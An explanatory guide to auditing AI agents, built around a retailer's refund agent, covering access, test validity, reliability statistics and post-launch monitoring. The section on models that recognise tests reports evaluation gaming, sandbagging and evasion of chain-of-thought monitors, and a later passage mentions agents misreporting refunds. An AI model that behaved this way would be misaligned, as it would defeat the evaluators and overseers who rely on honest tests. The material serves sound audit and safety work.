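Before collecting any results, the auditor records exactly what the audit covers. For the refund agent, this means the model version, its instructions, the tools it can use, its payment limit, any filters, the randomness settings, and the text of the refund policy. The model's name is not enough because several versions can share it. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) notes that its comparison scores for older models may come from later versions and may differ from the scores OpenAI published at launch.

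SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra show how much a system's configuration can affect the results of an audit. SecureBio examined several variants that shared the same underlying model but had different safeguards. One benchmark measures whether a model will help someone evade the screening that companies apply to orders for synthetic DNA. The system refused every request when OpenAI's biological classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous exchanges, were on. With the classifiers off, an early variant refused only 2.1% of requests, although earlier models had refused all of them without classifiers. SecureBio reported the change, and OpenAI supplied an updated variant that again refused 100%. An auditor who had tested only the complete product would have seen it refuse every request throughout and missed the loss of one of its two layers of protection.

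The auditor then confirms that the tested system matches the one in use. An auditor with access to the files can compare their hashes with those of the live system. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any part of a file changes. The retailer's auditor can do this for the agent's instructions and payment program, but the model runs on the developer's computers. For the model, the auditor has to rely on the developer's version label and indirect checks, such as sending the same requests to the trial copy and the live agent, using ordinary-looking accounts for the live agent. Since a model's answers vary, the auditor has to compare many replies statistically to judge whether the two systems differ.

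Evaluators sometimes deliberately test a system that differs from the one the public uses. AISI switched off the cybersecurity safeguards for its tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, and warns that the results do not reflect public deployment. Tests without safeguards show what a model could do if its safeguards failed, while tests with them on show what users can obtain. A report that confuses the two will either frighten readers or give them false reassurance.

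Timing can also create a mismatch between the model tested and the model released. SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October, delivered preliminary findings four days later, received updated launch candidates on 6 November and submitted its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November. A launch candidate can still change, so auditors on such a timetable have good reason to repeat a few tests on the released product.

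The auditor next examines records of real use. The auditor should choose the sample, because a retailer could leave out embarrassing conversations. The sample should include conversations that customers abandoned and cases that the agent passed to staff. The auditor may also take extra cases from rare but troublesome groups, such as requests with photographs.

The auditor also repeats some of the developer's own tests. Repeating them all is expensive, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an association of frontier AI developers, advises assessors to concentrate on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. Repetition can uncover programming errors, biased scoring, and results that change when someone slightly rewords a question. Nineteen days after publishing the system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI corrected the model's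 scores on HealthBench, a set of health-related tests, because it found that it had run them with the wrong configuration.

The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that repeating tests has limits. Assessors need a nearly identical model and a full record of the original procedure, including exact prompts and scoring rules, which developers often find difficult to provide. The forum recommends a separate review of whether the tests measure the right thing. The two checks complement each other, since a reviewer who only reads a test's design will not discover that someone ran it incorrectly.

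The auditor then runs new tests to cover what the developer left out, and should use them to look for evidence against the claim. One team member could work only on getting the refund agent to pay a forbidden refund, with a bonus for success. The auditor can also ask the retailer's engineers how they would cheat the agent, and request the tests the retailer ran but never reported. If none of this produces a failure, the auditor can describe how hard the team looked. OpenAI cautions in a revision to the GPT-6 Astra card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

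### Security, trade secrets and privacy

Developers have serious reasons to limit access. Each account created for an auditor gives a thief another way to reach a model's weights, and details of how a company trains its models are valuable to competitors. Logs contain customers' names, addresses and complaints, which the customers did not agree to share with an auditor.

Hurel and colleagues developed their framework for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence and security think tank, with support from Google and contributions from 39 experts. They describe a deadlock in which developers restrict access because of security concerns and evaluators consequently lack the information they need. Part of the problem, in their view, is that nobody has properly mapped the risks. They identify seven:

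- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its capabilities
- manipulation of the model
- the bypassing of its safeguards
- accidental exposure of information
- compromised login details
- access that persists after it should have ended

They then rate each risk for six types of access, from simple queries to training data and computing infrastructure. Access can then be graded, with stricter controls for more dangerous material. The auditor gets only the access the work requires, and only for as long as the work takes. For the refund agent, the retailer could give the auditor a login that opens only the March logs, records every search and expires at the end of April.

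A good technical answer to the fear of theft is what Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box access, in which the auditor runs analyses on the model through an interface but cannot copy its weights. In their comparison, this allows every white-box technique they list except copying. For example, the auditor can use gradients to search for messages that deceive the refund agent while the weights stay on the developer's computers. The interface needs careful design because a badly built one could leak the model a little at a time.

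Other material may be safer if auditors see it only on paper or on a screen in a guarded room. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a developer could show certain information to part of the audit team, on its own premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. Companies already share secrets under controlled terms with prospective buyers and with the security specialists they hire to break into their systems. However, the rest of the team and everyone who reads the report must trust the few who saw the material, so it is wise to include a specialist whom the developer did not choose.

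Trade secrets are harder to protect than weights, because an auditor who learns a training method will still know it after the audit. Brundage and colleagues propose that an AI system could summarise or analyse information too sensitive to share directly. This might work for simple questions, such as whether any training document contains the answers to a test. For broader questions, the auditor would first have to check the system on documents they already knew, and confirm that the developer had not configured it to omit information.

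Replacing names with codes can often protect privacy, but it sometimes destroys the evidence. An auditor needs the names to test whether the agent treats customers with foreign-sounding names worse. The auditor can instead write a program that makes the comparison on the retailer's computer and returns only the totals. The objections usually justify setting conditions on access more than refusing it. If a developer does refuse, its customers can still ask it to stop making claims that nobody else can check.

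### Legal protection for outside researchers

Uninvited researchers have none of these arrangements, and a product's terms of use may forbid what they need to do, such as creating fictitious accounts or trying to defeat safeguards. Matched applications, the method used in the classic discrimination experiments, depend on deception.

American law has become somewhat safer for researchers who audit algorithms. Christian Sandvig, whose work helped to establish such auditing, and other researchers challenged the main US law against computer hacking because they feared it made breaking a website's terms of use a crime. In 2020 a federal court ruled that it did not. Two years later the Justice Department told prosecutors not to bring charges under the law for good-faith security research. However, that policy concerns testing for and correcting security flaws, so it may not cover an audit of an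 AI agent that wrongly refuses customers refunds.

Neither change stops a company from suing a researcher for breach of contract or closing the researcher's account. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising on its platform. Losing an account can end a project as effectively as losing a lawsuit, because the researcher can no longer use the system.

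Brundage and colleagues address their proposal for safe harbours to both policymakers and developers. Legislators can limit lawsuits, and developers can promise not to close accounts. The proposal also aims to avoid a gap in liability. A researcher who tricks the refund agent into paying €20, reports the flaw and returns the money would be a good candidate for protection, but one who copies customers' addresses and posts them online should still be liable for the harm. It is harder to define the established practice that researchers must follow. If developers define it alone, they could require advance approval, which would leave uninvited researchers unprotected.

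### Why test results may not carry over to real use

An auditor with good access and honest records can still draw the wrong conclusion from a test. One common reason is contamination, which happens when a model's training data included the test questions or close copies of them. A high score may then reflect memory more than ability. Contamination can happen unintentionally, because many benchmarks are public and developers train models on enormous amounts of text from the internet.

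OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra's ability to turn known software flaws into working attacks. The model scored 100% on a benchmark called ExploitBench, compared with 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because exposure to historical flaws might have affected the results, OpenAI also built a version of the benchmark that used only flaws from the previous three months. New questions are a good remedy for this problem, but they stop being effective once they enter the next model's training data.

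To test the refund agent, an auditor can write new requests or change a decisive fact in an old one. If a published example has a coat returned on day 12, the auditor can change that to day 16. An agent that applies the corrected 14-day limit should refuse the refund, while one that just reproduces the example will still approve it.

Tests may also measure the wrong thing. The Frontier Model Forum asks whether "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model breaks into practice systems to find hidden text, measure the ability to carry out real attacks or only skill at puzzles. A test of knowledge about dangerous viruses may mostly measure knowledge of general microbiology. A test can also be so easy that every model passes it long before becoming dangerous, or so hard that a model that already poses a risk fails it.

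The choice of cases can distort a result even when each case is realistic. OpenAI built one set of safety tests around conversations that its existing models handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent average use. A small company can more easily make the opposite mistake and choose cases that are too easy. If the retailer's own staff write the test requests, they will describe purchases clearly and use the policy's vocabulary, unlike customers who write "the zip thing broke again" and attach a blurred photograph.

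### Models that recognise a test

A capable model may behave differently if it recognises an evaluation, just as a factory can clean up before an inspector's visit. Suppose all the auditor's trial requests come from accounts created on the same morning, and every coat costs €100. A model that notices this might apply the refund policy more carefully than usual, and the auditor would underestimate the errors that customers face.

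OpenAI studies a broader behaviour it calls "metagaming", a term from tabletop games for choosing a move using knowledge from outside the game. A model metagames when it reasons about how it will be graded, rewarded or monitored, as well as about the task. This is not harmful in itself. OpenAI uses the term "oversight gaming" in its system card for GPT-6 Astra for when a model also acts on this reasoning in a way that undermines what the test result is meant to show. An auditor needs to know about both, because a model's recognising a test does not prove that it behaved differently.

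In November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra (overview of the *GPT-6.2 System Card*, 2026, reproduced in Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026). In some tests, the newer model was also better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. It performed about as well as its predecessor on most alignment tests.

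Mowshowitz expects evaluations to become more misleading over time and concludes that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground. That may be right, but the scores cannot establish it, since a model might recognise more tests without behaving differently in them. It is safer to infer that an unchanged score is now weaker evidence of unchanged behaviour.

It is also hard to measure how often a model recognises a test. OpenAI's published measure counts metagaming that appears in the chain of thought, and the company warns that models may stop expressing it legibly there as training proceeds. When OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected. The conditions were artificial, and OpenAI found no sign that the model was hiding messages in ordinary-looking text. Even so, an auditor cannot treat the absence of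 metagaming from the chain of thought as proof that a model mistook a test for real work.

METR concludes from its work on GPT-5.6 Sol that it might become more worried about catastrophic misalignment if future models show far fewer undesirable tendencies, because the models could have learned to evade detection. It argues that traditional testing before release cannot rule this out, and that doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. With that access, auditors could compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in the company's daily work.

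Developers can also make tests more like real work. OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra through a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks from its employees' use of Codex, its coding agent. The model received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Tests based on real tasks should be harder to recognise as tests, so this result is better evidence than one from an invented scenario. But OpenAI also found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write down incriminating information. If the flags depend on written reasoning, some of the drop may reflect misbehaviour that was harder to detect.

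The refund agent is easier to check because the retailer has thousands of real decisions that reviewers can judge against the policy. If the agent makes two mistakes per thousand in the auditor's trials but eight per thousand in real requests of the same kind, the auditor should rely on the results from real requests and find out how the trials differed.

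## Testing whether a system is reliable

Suppose the retailer claims that the refund agent makes no more than five wrong decisions per thousand, and an auditor gives the agent 300 requests, all of which it decides correctly. This does not settle whether the claim is true, because an agent that makes eight wrong decisions per thousand has about a 9% chance of deciding all 300 correctly (0.992³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.09). The auditor needs to know how many trials are enough, how much evidence each one adds, and how long the results stay valid.

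### What a reliability claim needs

Pan and colleagues argue that a reliability claim is valid only if it comes with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and documented evidence. The retailer's criterion already covers most of the first two, but Pan and colleagues would also count a correct answer as a failure if invalid reasoning led to it. Suppose a customer returns a coat on day 12 and the agent approves the refund because it misread the purchase date as yesterday's. The refund is correct, but the same misreading would lead the agent to approve a return on day 40. They also count it as a success when a system detects that it lacks information and hands the case to a person.

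Both rules are sensible but awkward to apply. The reasoning a model writes down may not be what produced its answer, as Pan and colleagues acknowledge, which complicates the first rule. Under the second, an agent that handed every request to staff would have a perfect record. An auditor can therefore count bad reasoning separately from wrong decisions, and report the share of requests handed over next to the error rate.

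Researchers disagree about how much of traditional reliability engineering applies to AI. The usual engineering definition of reliability assumes people agree on what a failure is, know which demands the system will face, and can state its operating conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue none of this holds yet for AI agents, which may encounter any web page, tool or instruction. They therefore measure patterns of behaviour instead of estimating a probability of failure. Pan and colleagues think the older methods still work if engineers reinterpret some of the terms, for example by treating model retraining as a repair.

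The disagreement matters less for a narrow system than for a general one. The retailer can describe the requests its agent receives and say which decisions are wrong, so an auditor can estimate a failure rate. Nobody can do that for a general-purpose assistant without first choosing a particular use.

### Measuring the four dimensions

Rabanser and colleagues' four dimensions are consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Each has its own measures, and an auditor could calculate all of them for the refund agent.

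To measure consistency, the auditor runs each request several times. If p is the share of runs in which the agent decides correctly, then

outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²

and the agent's score is the average over all requests.

| Correct decisions in five runs | p | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.36 |
| 0 | 0.0 | 1.00 |

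An agent that gets a request wrong every time gets the same consistency score as one that always gets it right. Rabanser and colleagues designed the score this way to separate consistency from accuracy. A retailer can find and fix a mistake more easily if it recurs on the same requests than if it comes and goes. When there are few runs, even random decisions score above zero on average. An agent that tossed a coin for every decision would average 0.2 over five runs, because five tosses never split evenly. The framework also measures whether the agent takes similar steps each time, in a similar order and at a similar cost.

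Robustness compares accuracy under changed conditions with accuracy under ordinary ones:

robustness = accuracy under changed conditions ÷ ordinary accuracy, with a maximum of 1

The changes are faults in the agent's tools, new data formats, and instructions reworded without changing their meaning. If the refund agent decides 96% of requests correctly in the customers' original wording but 84% after someone rephrases them, its robustness to wording is 0.84 ÷ 0.96 = 0.875. An agent that performs poorly can still score 1 if the changes don't make it worse.

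Predictability concerns whether the agent's confidence is a good guide to its success. For calibration, the auditor sorts decisions into groups by stated confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

calibration = 1 − the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by group size

Suppose the agent is on average 95% confident about 800 requests and gets 92% of them right. It is 70% confident about another 200 and gets half of them right. The average gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.8 × 0.03 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.064, so calibration is 1 − 0.064, or about 0.94. An agent that was 94% confident about every request and got 94% of them right would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would not help staff choose which decisions to check. Rabanser and colleagues therefore also measure discrimination, the chance that the agent was more confident in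 a randomly chosen correct decision than in a randomly chosen wrong one.

The safety score, which is 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and its average severity, can stay high despite a few serious violations. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) avoids this by keeping the measures separate and setting a minimum for them before the runs begin.

### The Princeton experiment

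Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University applied these measures to 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files and reason in several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service, including refunds and booking changes. The researchers kept only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because an earlier study had found errors in the other 24.

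Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers set the models' temperature, which controls how randomly they choose words, to zero where possible. They then repeated the tasks with reworded instructions, with altered data formats, and with faults injected into 20% of tool calls. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. Another language model checked the transcripts for violations.

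Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but the overall reliability score improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* reports that two of the four newer models added for the final version, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors.

Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, while discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA. Agents handled broken tools well, but some did much worse when the instructions were reworded. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can find more ways to approach a task. The most common violation on τ-bench was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

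The main finding depends partly on how the researchers calculated the reliability score, which is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. All 15 agents on the tracker already score at least 0.84 for robustness, so a third of the reliability score has little room to rise. The score also excludes accuracy by design. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA lists one agent that answers 25.7% of questions correctly and scores 0.82 for reliability, and another that answers 79.2% correctly and scores 0.84. Much of the first agent's score comes from failing consistently, and few people would call it reliable in the ordinary sense.

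The experiment therefore gives good evidence that an accurate agent is not automatically consistent, and weaker evidence that agents have become only slightly more dependable. The researchers also acknowledge that the model that judged safety can make mistakes, and that they used only two benchmarks, with one scaffold (the program that connects a model to its tools) for each. Another scaffold might have produced different results.

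The team also had to correct its own tests. An earlier consistency formula gave a score of zero to every task on which an agent's five results were not identical. Some agents could find GAIA's answers, either in a file the researchers had left accessible or on websites that host copies of the benchmark. The researchers fixed these faults and published the changes. Such openness matters in an audit too, because a mistake in the test can be mistaken for a property of the system.

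### Getting it right every time

Suppose eight customers return the same faulty coat and describe the problem in the same words. If the agent decides such a request correctly 90% of the time, and each run is independent, the chance that all eight get the right answer is 0.9⁸ ≈ 43%. At the retailer's claimed rate of 99.5%, the chance would be about 96%.

Average accuracy does not show how consistently an agent handles the same request, because failures can be spread across all requests or concentrated in a few. An agent with 90% accuracy might have a 90% chance of success on every request, or it might always get nine requests in ten right and always get the tenth wrong. If each request were run eight times, the first agent would get all eight runs right for 43% of requests, and the second for 90%. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*,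 therefore distinguish the chance of at least one success in k attempts from the chance of k successes. The chance of at least one success matters to a programmer who can try several answers and keep the one that works, but a retailer needs to know the chance that every attempt succeeds, because a customer who receives a wrong refusal may never ask again.

In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave newer models 507 simulated business tasks, including refunds for part of an order, and ran each task 20 times. They graded the final state of the business's records, so an agent that said it had paid a refund but had not would fail.

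| Model | Success per attempt | Tasks completed in all 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

If Claude Opus 5 had the same 66.5% chance of success on every task, it would have completed only about 0.03% of them 20 times in a row. Its failures must therefore be concentrated in particular tasks. A company could look for those tasks and give them to staff, which would be harder with Kimi-K3. The two models are nine percentage points apart on single attempts but 30 points apart on the stricter measure.

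Requiring success in every run, rather than at least one, can reverse a ranking. On the programming tasks in *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once on 47 tasks and GPT-6 Astra on 36. But GPT-6 Astra earned it in all five runs on 15 tasks, compared with nine for Claude Opus 5.5. A third model, Claude Fable 5.1, varied the most on individual tasks, but its total score was the steadiest from run to run because gains on some tasks offset losses on others. An auditor who repeated the whole benchmark and compared only the totals would have judged it the most consistent model. In *OpenGameEval* (2026), which tests programming in a game engine, success fell by about 31 points when the criterion changed from at least one success in five runs to success in all five.

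Newer evidence on robustness is less reassuring than Princeton's. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) compared ordinary tasks with versions that added hazards. The five strongest models solved 92.9% of the ordinary versions and 46.3% of the hazardous ones, which would give a robustness score of about 0.5. GPT-6 Astra was fifth on the ordinary tasks and first on the hazardous ones. Rabanser and colleagues had warned that the changes they tested were only a subset of what agents face in practice. A high robustness score therefore applies only to the kinds of change tested.

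These studies show that the best current models still often fail at work they can sometimes do. None of the studies repeated Princeton's tasks, so they cannot show whether agents have become more reliable since.

### How many clean trials are enough

If the agent's true error rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n correct decisions in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. If the agent makes no errors in n trials, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is the highest p that would still produce that result at least 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives a bound of about 3/n. After 300 trials without an error, the bound is about 1%, so the auditor can say only that the agent probably makes fewer than ten errors per thousand decisions, and a stricter claim would need many more trials.

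| Claim about the error rate | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| Below 10 in 1,000 | 299 |
| Below 5 in 1,000 | 598 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

The retailer allowed at most ten wrong decisions per thousand for each type of difficult request. The auditor therefore needs at least 299 messages with spelling mistakes, 299 that mix two languages and 299 photographs of receipts.

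Requiring a sample with no errors is also unfair to good agents. An agent that makes two wrong decisions per thousand easily meets the retailer's main claim, but it has about a 70% chance of making at least one in 598 trials. With a larger sample of about 2,100 trials, the auditor can accept up to five errors. An agent at the limit of five per thousand would then pass only about 5% of the time, while the agent with two per thousand would pass about 75% of the time. An agent with a true rate of six per thousand would pass about 1% of the time, compared with 45% if the auditor accepted up to five errors in only 1,000 decisions.

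The extra trials need little computing but a lot of human work. If three reviewers judge each decision, 2,100 trials require 6,300 judgements. Reviewers also make mistakes, which the formula doesn't account for. If they overlook a fifth of the wrong decisions, an agent that makes six wrong decisions per thousand will appear to make 4.8 and so to meet the claim.

### Sixty tasks in fifty variants

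To save work, an auditor might write 60 requests and produce 50 variants of each by changing the customer's name, the garment and the wording. The resulting 3,000 trials are not independent, so they support a claim of fewer than one error per thousand less well than 3,000 independent trials would. If the agent misunderstands the rule about opened packaging, it will probably get most or all of the 50 variants of a request that depends on that rule wrong.

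Statisticians correct for this with the correlation between results from the same group. If it is 0.1, which is an assumption for this example, the 3,000 trials are worth

3,000 ÷ (1 + (50 − 1) × 0.1) = 3,000 ÷ 5.9 ≈ 508

independent ones. With no failures, the upper bound is then roughly 3/508, or about six errors per thousand. The auditor could no longer support even the retailer's claim of five.

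More variants would hardly help. Milletarì and Kundu show that the uncertainty in an average success rate comes from two sources:

variance of the average = (variance between tasks + variance within a task ÷ runs per task) ÷ number of tasks

Extra runs reduce only the variance within a task. Under the same assumption, 60 tasks could never give more information than 60 ÷ 0.1 = 600 independent trials, even with a million variants each. If the auditor instead wrote 300 tasks with ten variants each, the same 3,000 trials would give as much information as about 1,579 independent ones. Milletarì and Kundu add that more attempts cannot make up for a set of tasks that does not represent real use.

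The true correlation may be much higher than 0.1. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) measured 0.78 between repeated scores on the same task for an agent running on a Sonnet model. At that level, the 3,000 trials would provide only as much information as about 76 independent ones. Exact repeats resemble each other more than reworded variants do, so 0.78 is probably too high for the refund test. The auditor could estimate the correlation from the results unless every trial succeeded, which would leave no variation to analyse. In that case it is safer to use the number of different requests as the sample size.

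Correlated errors also make it less effective to have one agent check another. Suppose the retailer adds an agent to check the first one's decisions. If the first makes a mistake in 1% of cases and the checker independently misses 1% of mistakes, one decision in 10,000 will contain an uncorrected error. Pan and colleagues warn against multiplying error rates this way, citing experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together. If the checker shares the misunderstanding behind half of the first agent's mistakes, about one decision in 200 will still be wrong, so the auditor has to test the two agents together.

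### Rates need a measure of use

Suppose a refund agent decides 10,000 requests in March and 30,000 in December, and reviewers find 30 wrong decisions in March and 45 in December. The number of errors rose, but the error rate fell from 3 to 1.5 per thousand requests. Engineers call the amount of use "exposure". It could be measured in requests for a refund agent, and in hours of work or tool calls for other agents.

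Pan and colleagues demonstrate the difference with self-driving cars. California required companies to report each time a test car left autonomous mode, for example because the driver took over. The researchers reanalysed 479 of these disengagements from December 2017 to November 2019, along with the miles each company's cars had driven.

| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Estimated monthly change in the rate |
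|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2% (not distinguishable from no change) |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −14% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +1% (not distinguishable from no change) |

Waymo had the most disengagements but the lowest rate per mile, because its cars drove about 2.7 million miles. Zoox had about a quarter as many disengagements in fewer than 100,000 miles, so its rate was seven times as high.

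To estimate the trends, the researchers assumed that each company's rate of disengagements per mile changed by a constant percentage each month, and multiplied that rate by the miles driven to get the expected number of disengagements. The simplest version of this model also assumes that disengagements occur independently. Waymo's disengagements came in clusters, with about twice the variance that the model predicts. After allowing for this, the researchers could no longer tell Waymo's small improvement from chance, and they concluded that the right response was to keep monitoring. Cruise's decline remained clear at 7% a month, which would more than halve its rate in a year.

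Even a correct disengagement rate can be misleading, because a disengagement is not a crash, and a dangerous manoeuvre is not counted if the driver fails to intervene. The companies may also have driven on different roads, and a mile on an empty highway is easier than one in a city centre. The figures are too old to show how safe today's cars are, but the method applies to any system whose operator records both its failures and its use. Public collections of AI incidents usually lack data on how much the systems were used, so Pan and colleagues use them to study the causes of failures rather than to estimate how common failures are.

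An auditor who deliberately tests difficult cases also has to weight the results by how often those cases occur in real use. Suppose half of the test requests contain photographs, and the agent gets 20 per thousand of those wrong, compared with 2 per thousand of the typed requests. The error rate for the whole test is 11 per thousand. If only 5% of real requests contain photographs, the error rate for customers is 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 20 = 2.9 per thousand. Both figures are useful, but only the second is relevant to a claim about how the agent performs in an ordinary month.

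### An international specification in preparation

Auditors may eventually have a common method for such calculations. ISO/IEC's *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Reliability assessment of AI systems* (2024) proposes a technical specification, TS 25570, that would set out metrics and a statistical procedure. According to ISO/IEC, the committee was still studying a working draft in May 2026.

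The project defines reliability more narrowly than Rabanser and colleagues do. Its proposal focuses on how long a system runs without failure in a given context, and excludes whether an output is correct, fair, safe, secure, ethical or robust. The retailer can still measure whether the refund agent decides correctly by defining a wrong decision as a failure, which is another reason to settle the definition of failure first.

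ISO/IEC's *Outline for Form 4*, attached to the proposal, lists statistical models that engineers already use to predict future failures from past ones. It also describes a bank's rule engine that had passed extensive testing, yet its measured chance of running for one hour without a failure was one in 100 million. The bank's engineers set a target of an 85% chance of running for 24 hours, and the model predicted that 45 faults remained to be found. The engineers found and fixed these faults, and the outline reports no failures since. This is one anecdote about an unnamed bank, but it illustrates how a program can pass its tests one at a time and still fail in continuous use.

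These methods depend on failure logs, so they suit systems that have been running for some time. They are less helpful for a new agent, or for one that changes so often that its past failures are weak evidence about future ones.

### Monitoring after launch

Tests before launch show only how the agent handled the requests someone thought to include. After launch, the retailer can check real decisions, but it has to choose how quickly to notice a problem and how many false alarms to accept.

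Suppose the agent decides 400 requests a day and reviewers check a random 50 of them, or 500 in ten days. At an error rate of two per thousand, they will find an average of one mistake in ten days. If the rate jumps to ten per thousand, they will find an average of five. If the retailer investigates whenever reviewers find at least four mistakes in ten days, it has about a 74% chance of noticing the jump in the first ten days. When the rate hasn't changed, it will have a false alarm in about 2% of ten-day periods. Investigating after three mistakes would raise the chance of noticing the jump to about 88%, but also raise the false alarm rate to about 8%. In the first ten days after the jump, the agent would make about 40 wrong decisions instead of eight. A retailer that finds this too slow has to pay for more reviews or look for earlier signs of trouble.

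Pan and colleagues suggest monitoring warning signs such as unusual requests, tool errors, strange sequences of actions, and changes in how often staff overrule the system. This takes less work than checking whether every decision is correct. For example, a sudden rise in handovers might reveal within hours that the date format in the order database has changed. But an agent that confidently applies the wrong rule may show none of these signs, so monitoring them cannot replace the random sample.

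When the potential harm is serious, noticing a problem afterwards is not enough. Pan and colleagues want every action with outside effects to pass through a separate checkpoint that the agent cannot alter. The retailer's payment program is already a partial checkpoint, since it rejects refunds after the deadline. A checkpoint also gives auditors evidence, because they can count how many forbidden payments the agent attempted and how many the program stopped. If attempts rise from 2 to 50 a month, the agent has become less reliable, even though no customer has received a wrong payment.

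### What to retest after a change

Pan and colleagues recommend that whenever someone changes a prompt, policy, model, tool or workflow, the operator should record the change and retest every part of the system it affects. Repeating all the tests after each small edit would be expensive, so the operator has to judge which parts the edit could affect.

| Change | What to retest |
|---|---|
| The return period rises from 10 to 14 days | Requests on either side of both limits, plus a small sample of everything else |
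| The developer replaces the language model | All types of request, including attacks and handovers |
| The payment limit rises from €200 to €1,000 | Expensive orders, and whether the accepted error rate is still tolerable at that price |
| Customers can now change the email address on an order | The new function in combination with every existing way to pay a refund |
| The shop opens in another country | A fresh sample of requests from the new customers, even if nobody has edited the agent |

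A new model needs the widest retest because nobody can predict which behaviour it will alter. ISO/IEC's outline describes a system that always uses the latest version of a supplier's forecasting model. The updates usually improve the forecasts, but some have broken the system because the new version's output no longer had the expected form. The supplier might consider such an update an ordinary product change, even though it causes a failure for the company that depends on the model. The company can ask the supplier for advance notice of updates, or keep using a fixed version until it has tested the new one.

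To compare two versions of a system, the auditor should run both on the same requests and have the same reviewers judge them, rather than rely on old scores. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Update* warns that scores from earlier system cards are generally not directly comparable with new ones, because the company's policies, graders and test data change over time.

The auditor should also check which requests the system gets wrong, as well as how many. Suppose the old and new versions each make four mistakes in 2,100 requests. The error rate is unchanged, but the update may have fixed all four old mistakes and introduced a new problem, for example if the new mistakes all involve customers who write in Polish.

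Some agents change without anyone installing an update. An agent that stores notes from past conversations may handle a request differently today because of a note it stored last week. Pan and colleagues would treat each change a system makes to itself as a new version, with its own record and tests, and would require human approval for important changes. Rabanser and colleagues also recommend repeating tests at regular intervals, even if the agent stays the same, because the conditions around it change. The refund agent might pass every test in November and then perform worse in January, when people return Christmas presents that someone else paid for.

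## Reaching and reporting a conclusion

When testing ends, the auditor must turn a list of findings into a conclusion that other people can use. Suppose the refund agent decided 10,000 requests in March, and reviewers compared its decisions with the corrected refund policy.

| Requests checked | Wrong decisions | Wrong per thousand | Retailer's limit per thousand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,100 drawn at random from all requests | 4 | 1.9 | 5 |
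| 500 with many spelling mistakes | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| 500 that mixed two languages | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| All 500 with photographs of receipts | 12 | 24 | 10 |

The auditor also noticed that the log's clock ran an hour slow in the last days of March because nobody had set it to summer time.

### Which errors matter

Accountants call an error or omission material if it could reasonably change what a report user decides. This depends on more than the size of the error. If the retailer had published an error rate of 3.0 per thousand and the correct figure was 3.3, hardly anyone would act differently. If it had published 4.8 and the correct figure was 5.1, the same difference of 0.3 would mean the retailer had broken its promise. Three miscounts of 0.1 would have the same effect, so auditors keep a running total of errors that are too small to matter individually.

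The slow clock could make a request from just after midnight on day 15 look like one from day 14. The auditor therefore checks the few requests logged in the last hour before a deadline. If the agent decided all of them correctly, the auditor can tell the retailer about the clock and leave it out of the conclusion.

A single error can be material, such as giving a customer's address to a violent former partner. Materiality also depends on the reader. An insurer that covers wrong payments would want to know if the agent's few mistakes all involved expensive coats, while a customer returning a €30 shirt would not care. The auditor should name the report's intended users and decide what would matter to them before seeing any results. Otherwise the auditor and the retailer can agree afterwards that an awkward finding is unimportant.

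### Limited and reasonable assurance

Accountants usually offer one of two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to state a conclusion positively, for example that the agent met its limit in March. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, much of it asking questions and comparing figures, and states the conclusion negatively, saying that nothing came to the auditor's attention to suggest that the agent missed its limit. The negative wording is easy to overlook, but it matters because an auditor who examined little had few chances to notice a problem.

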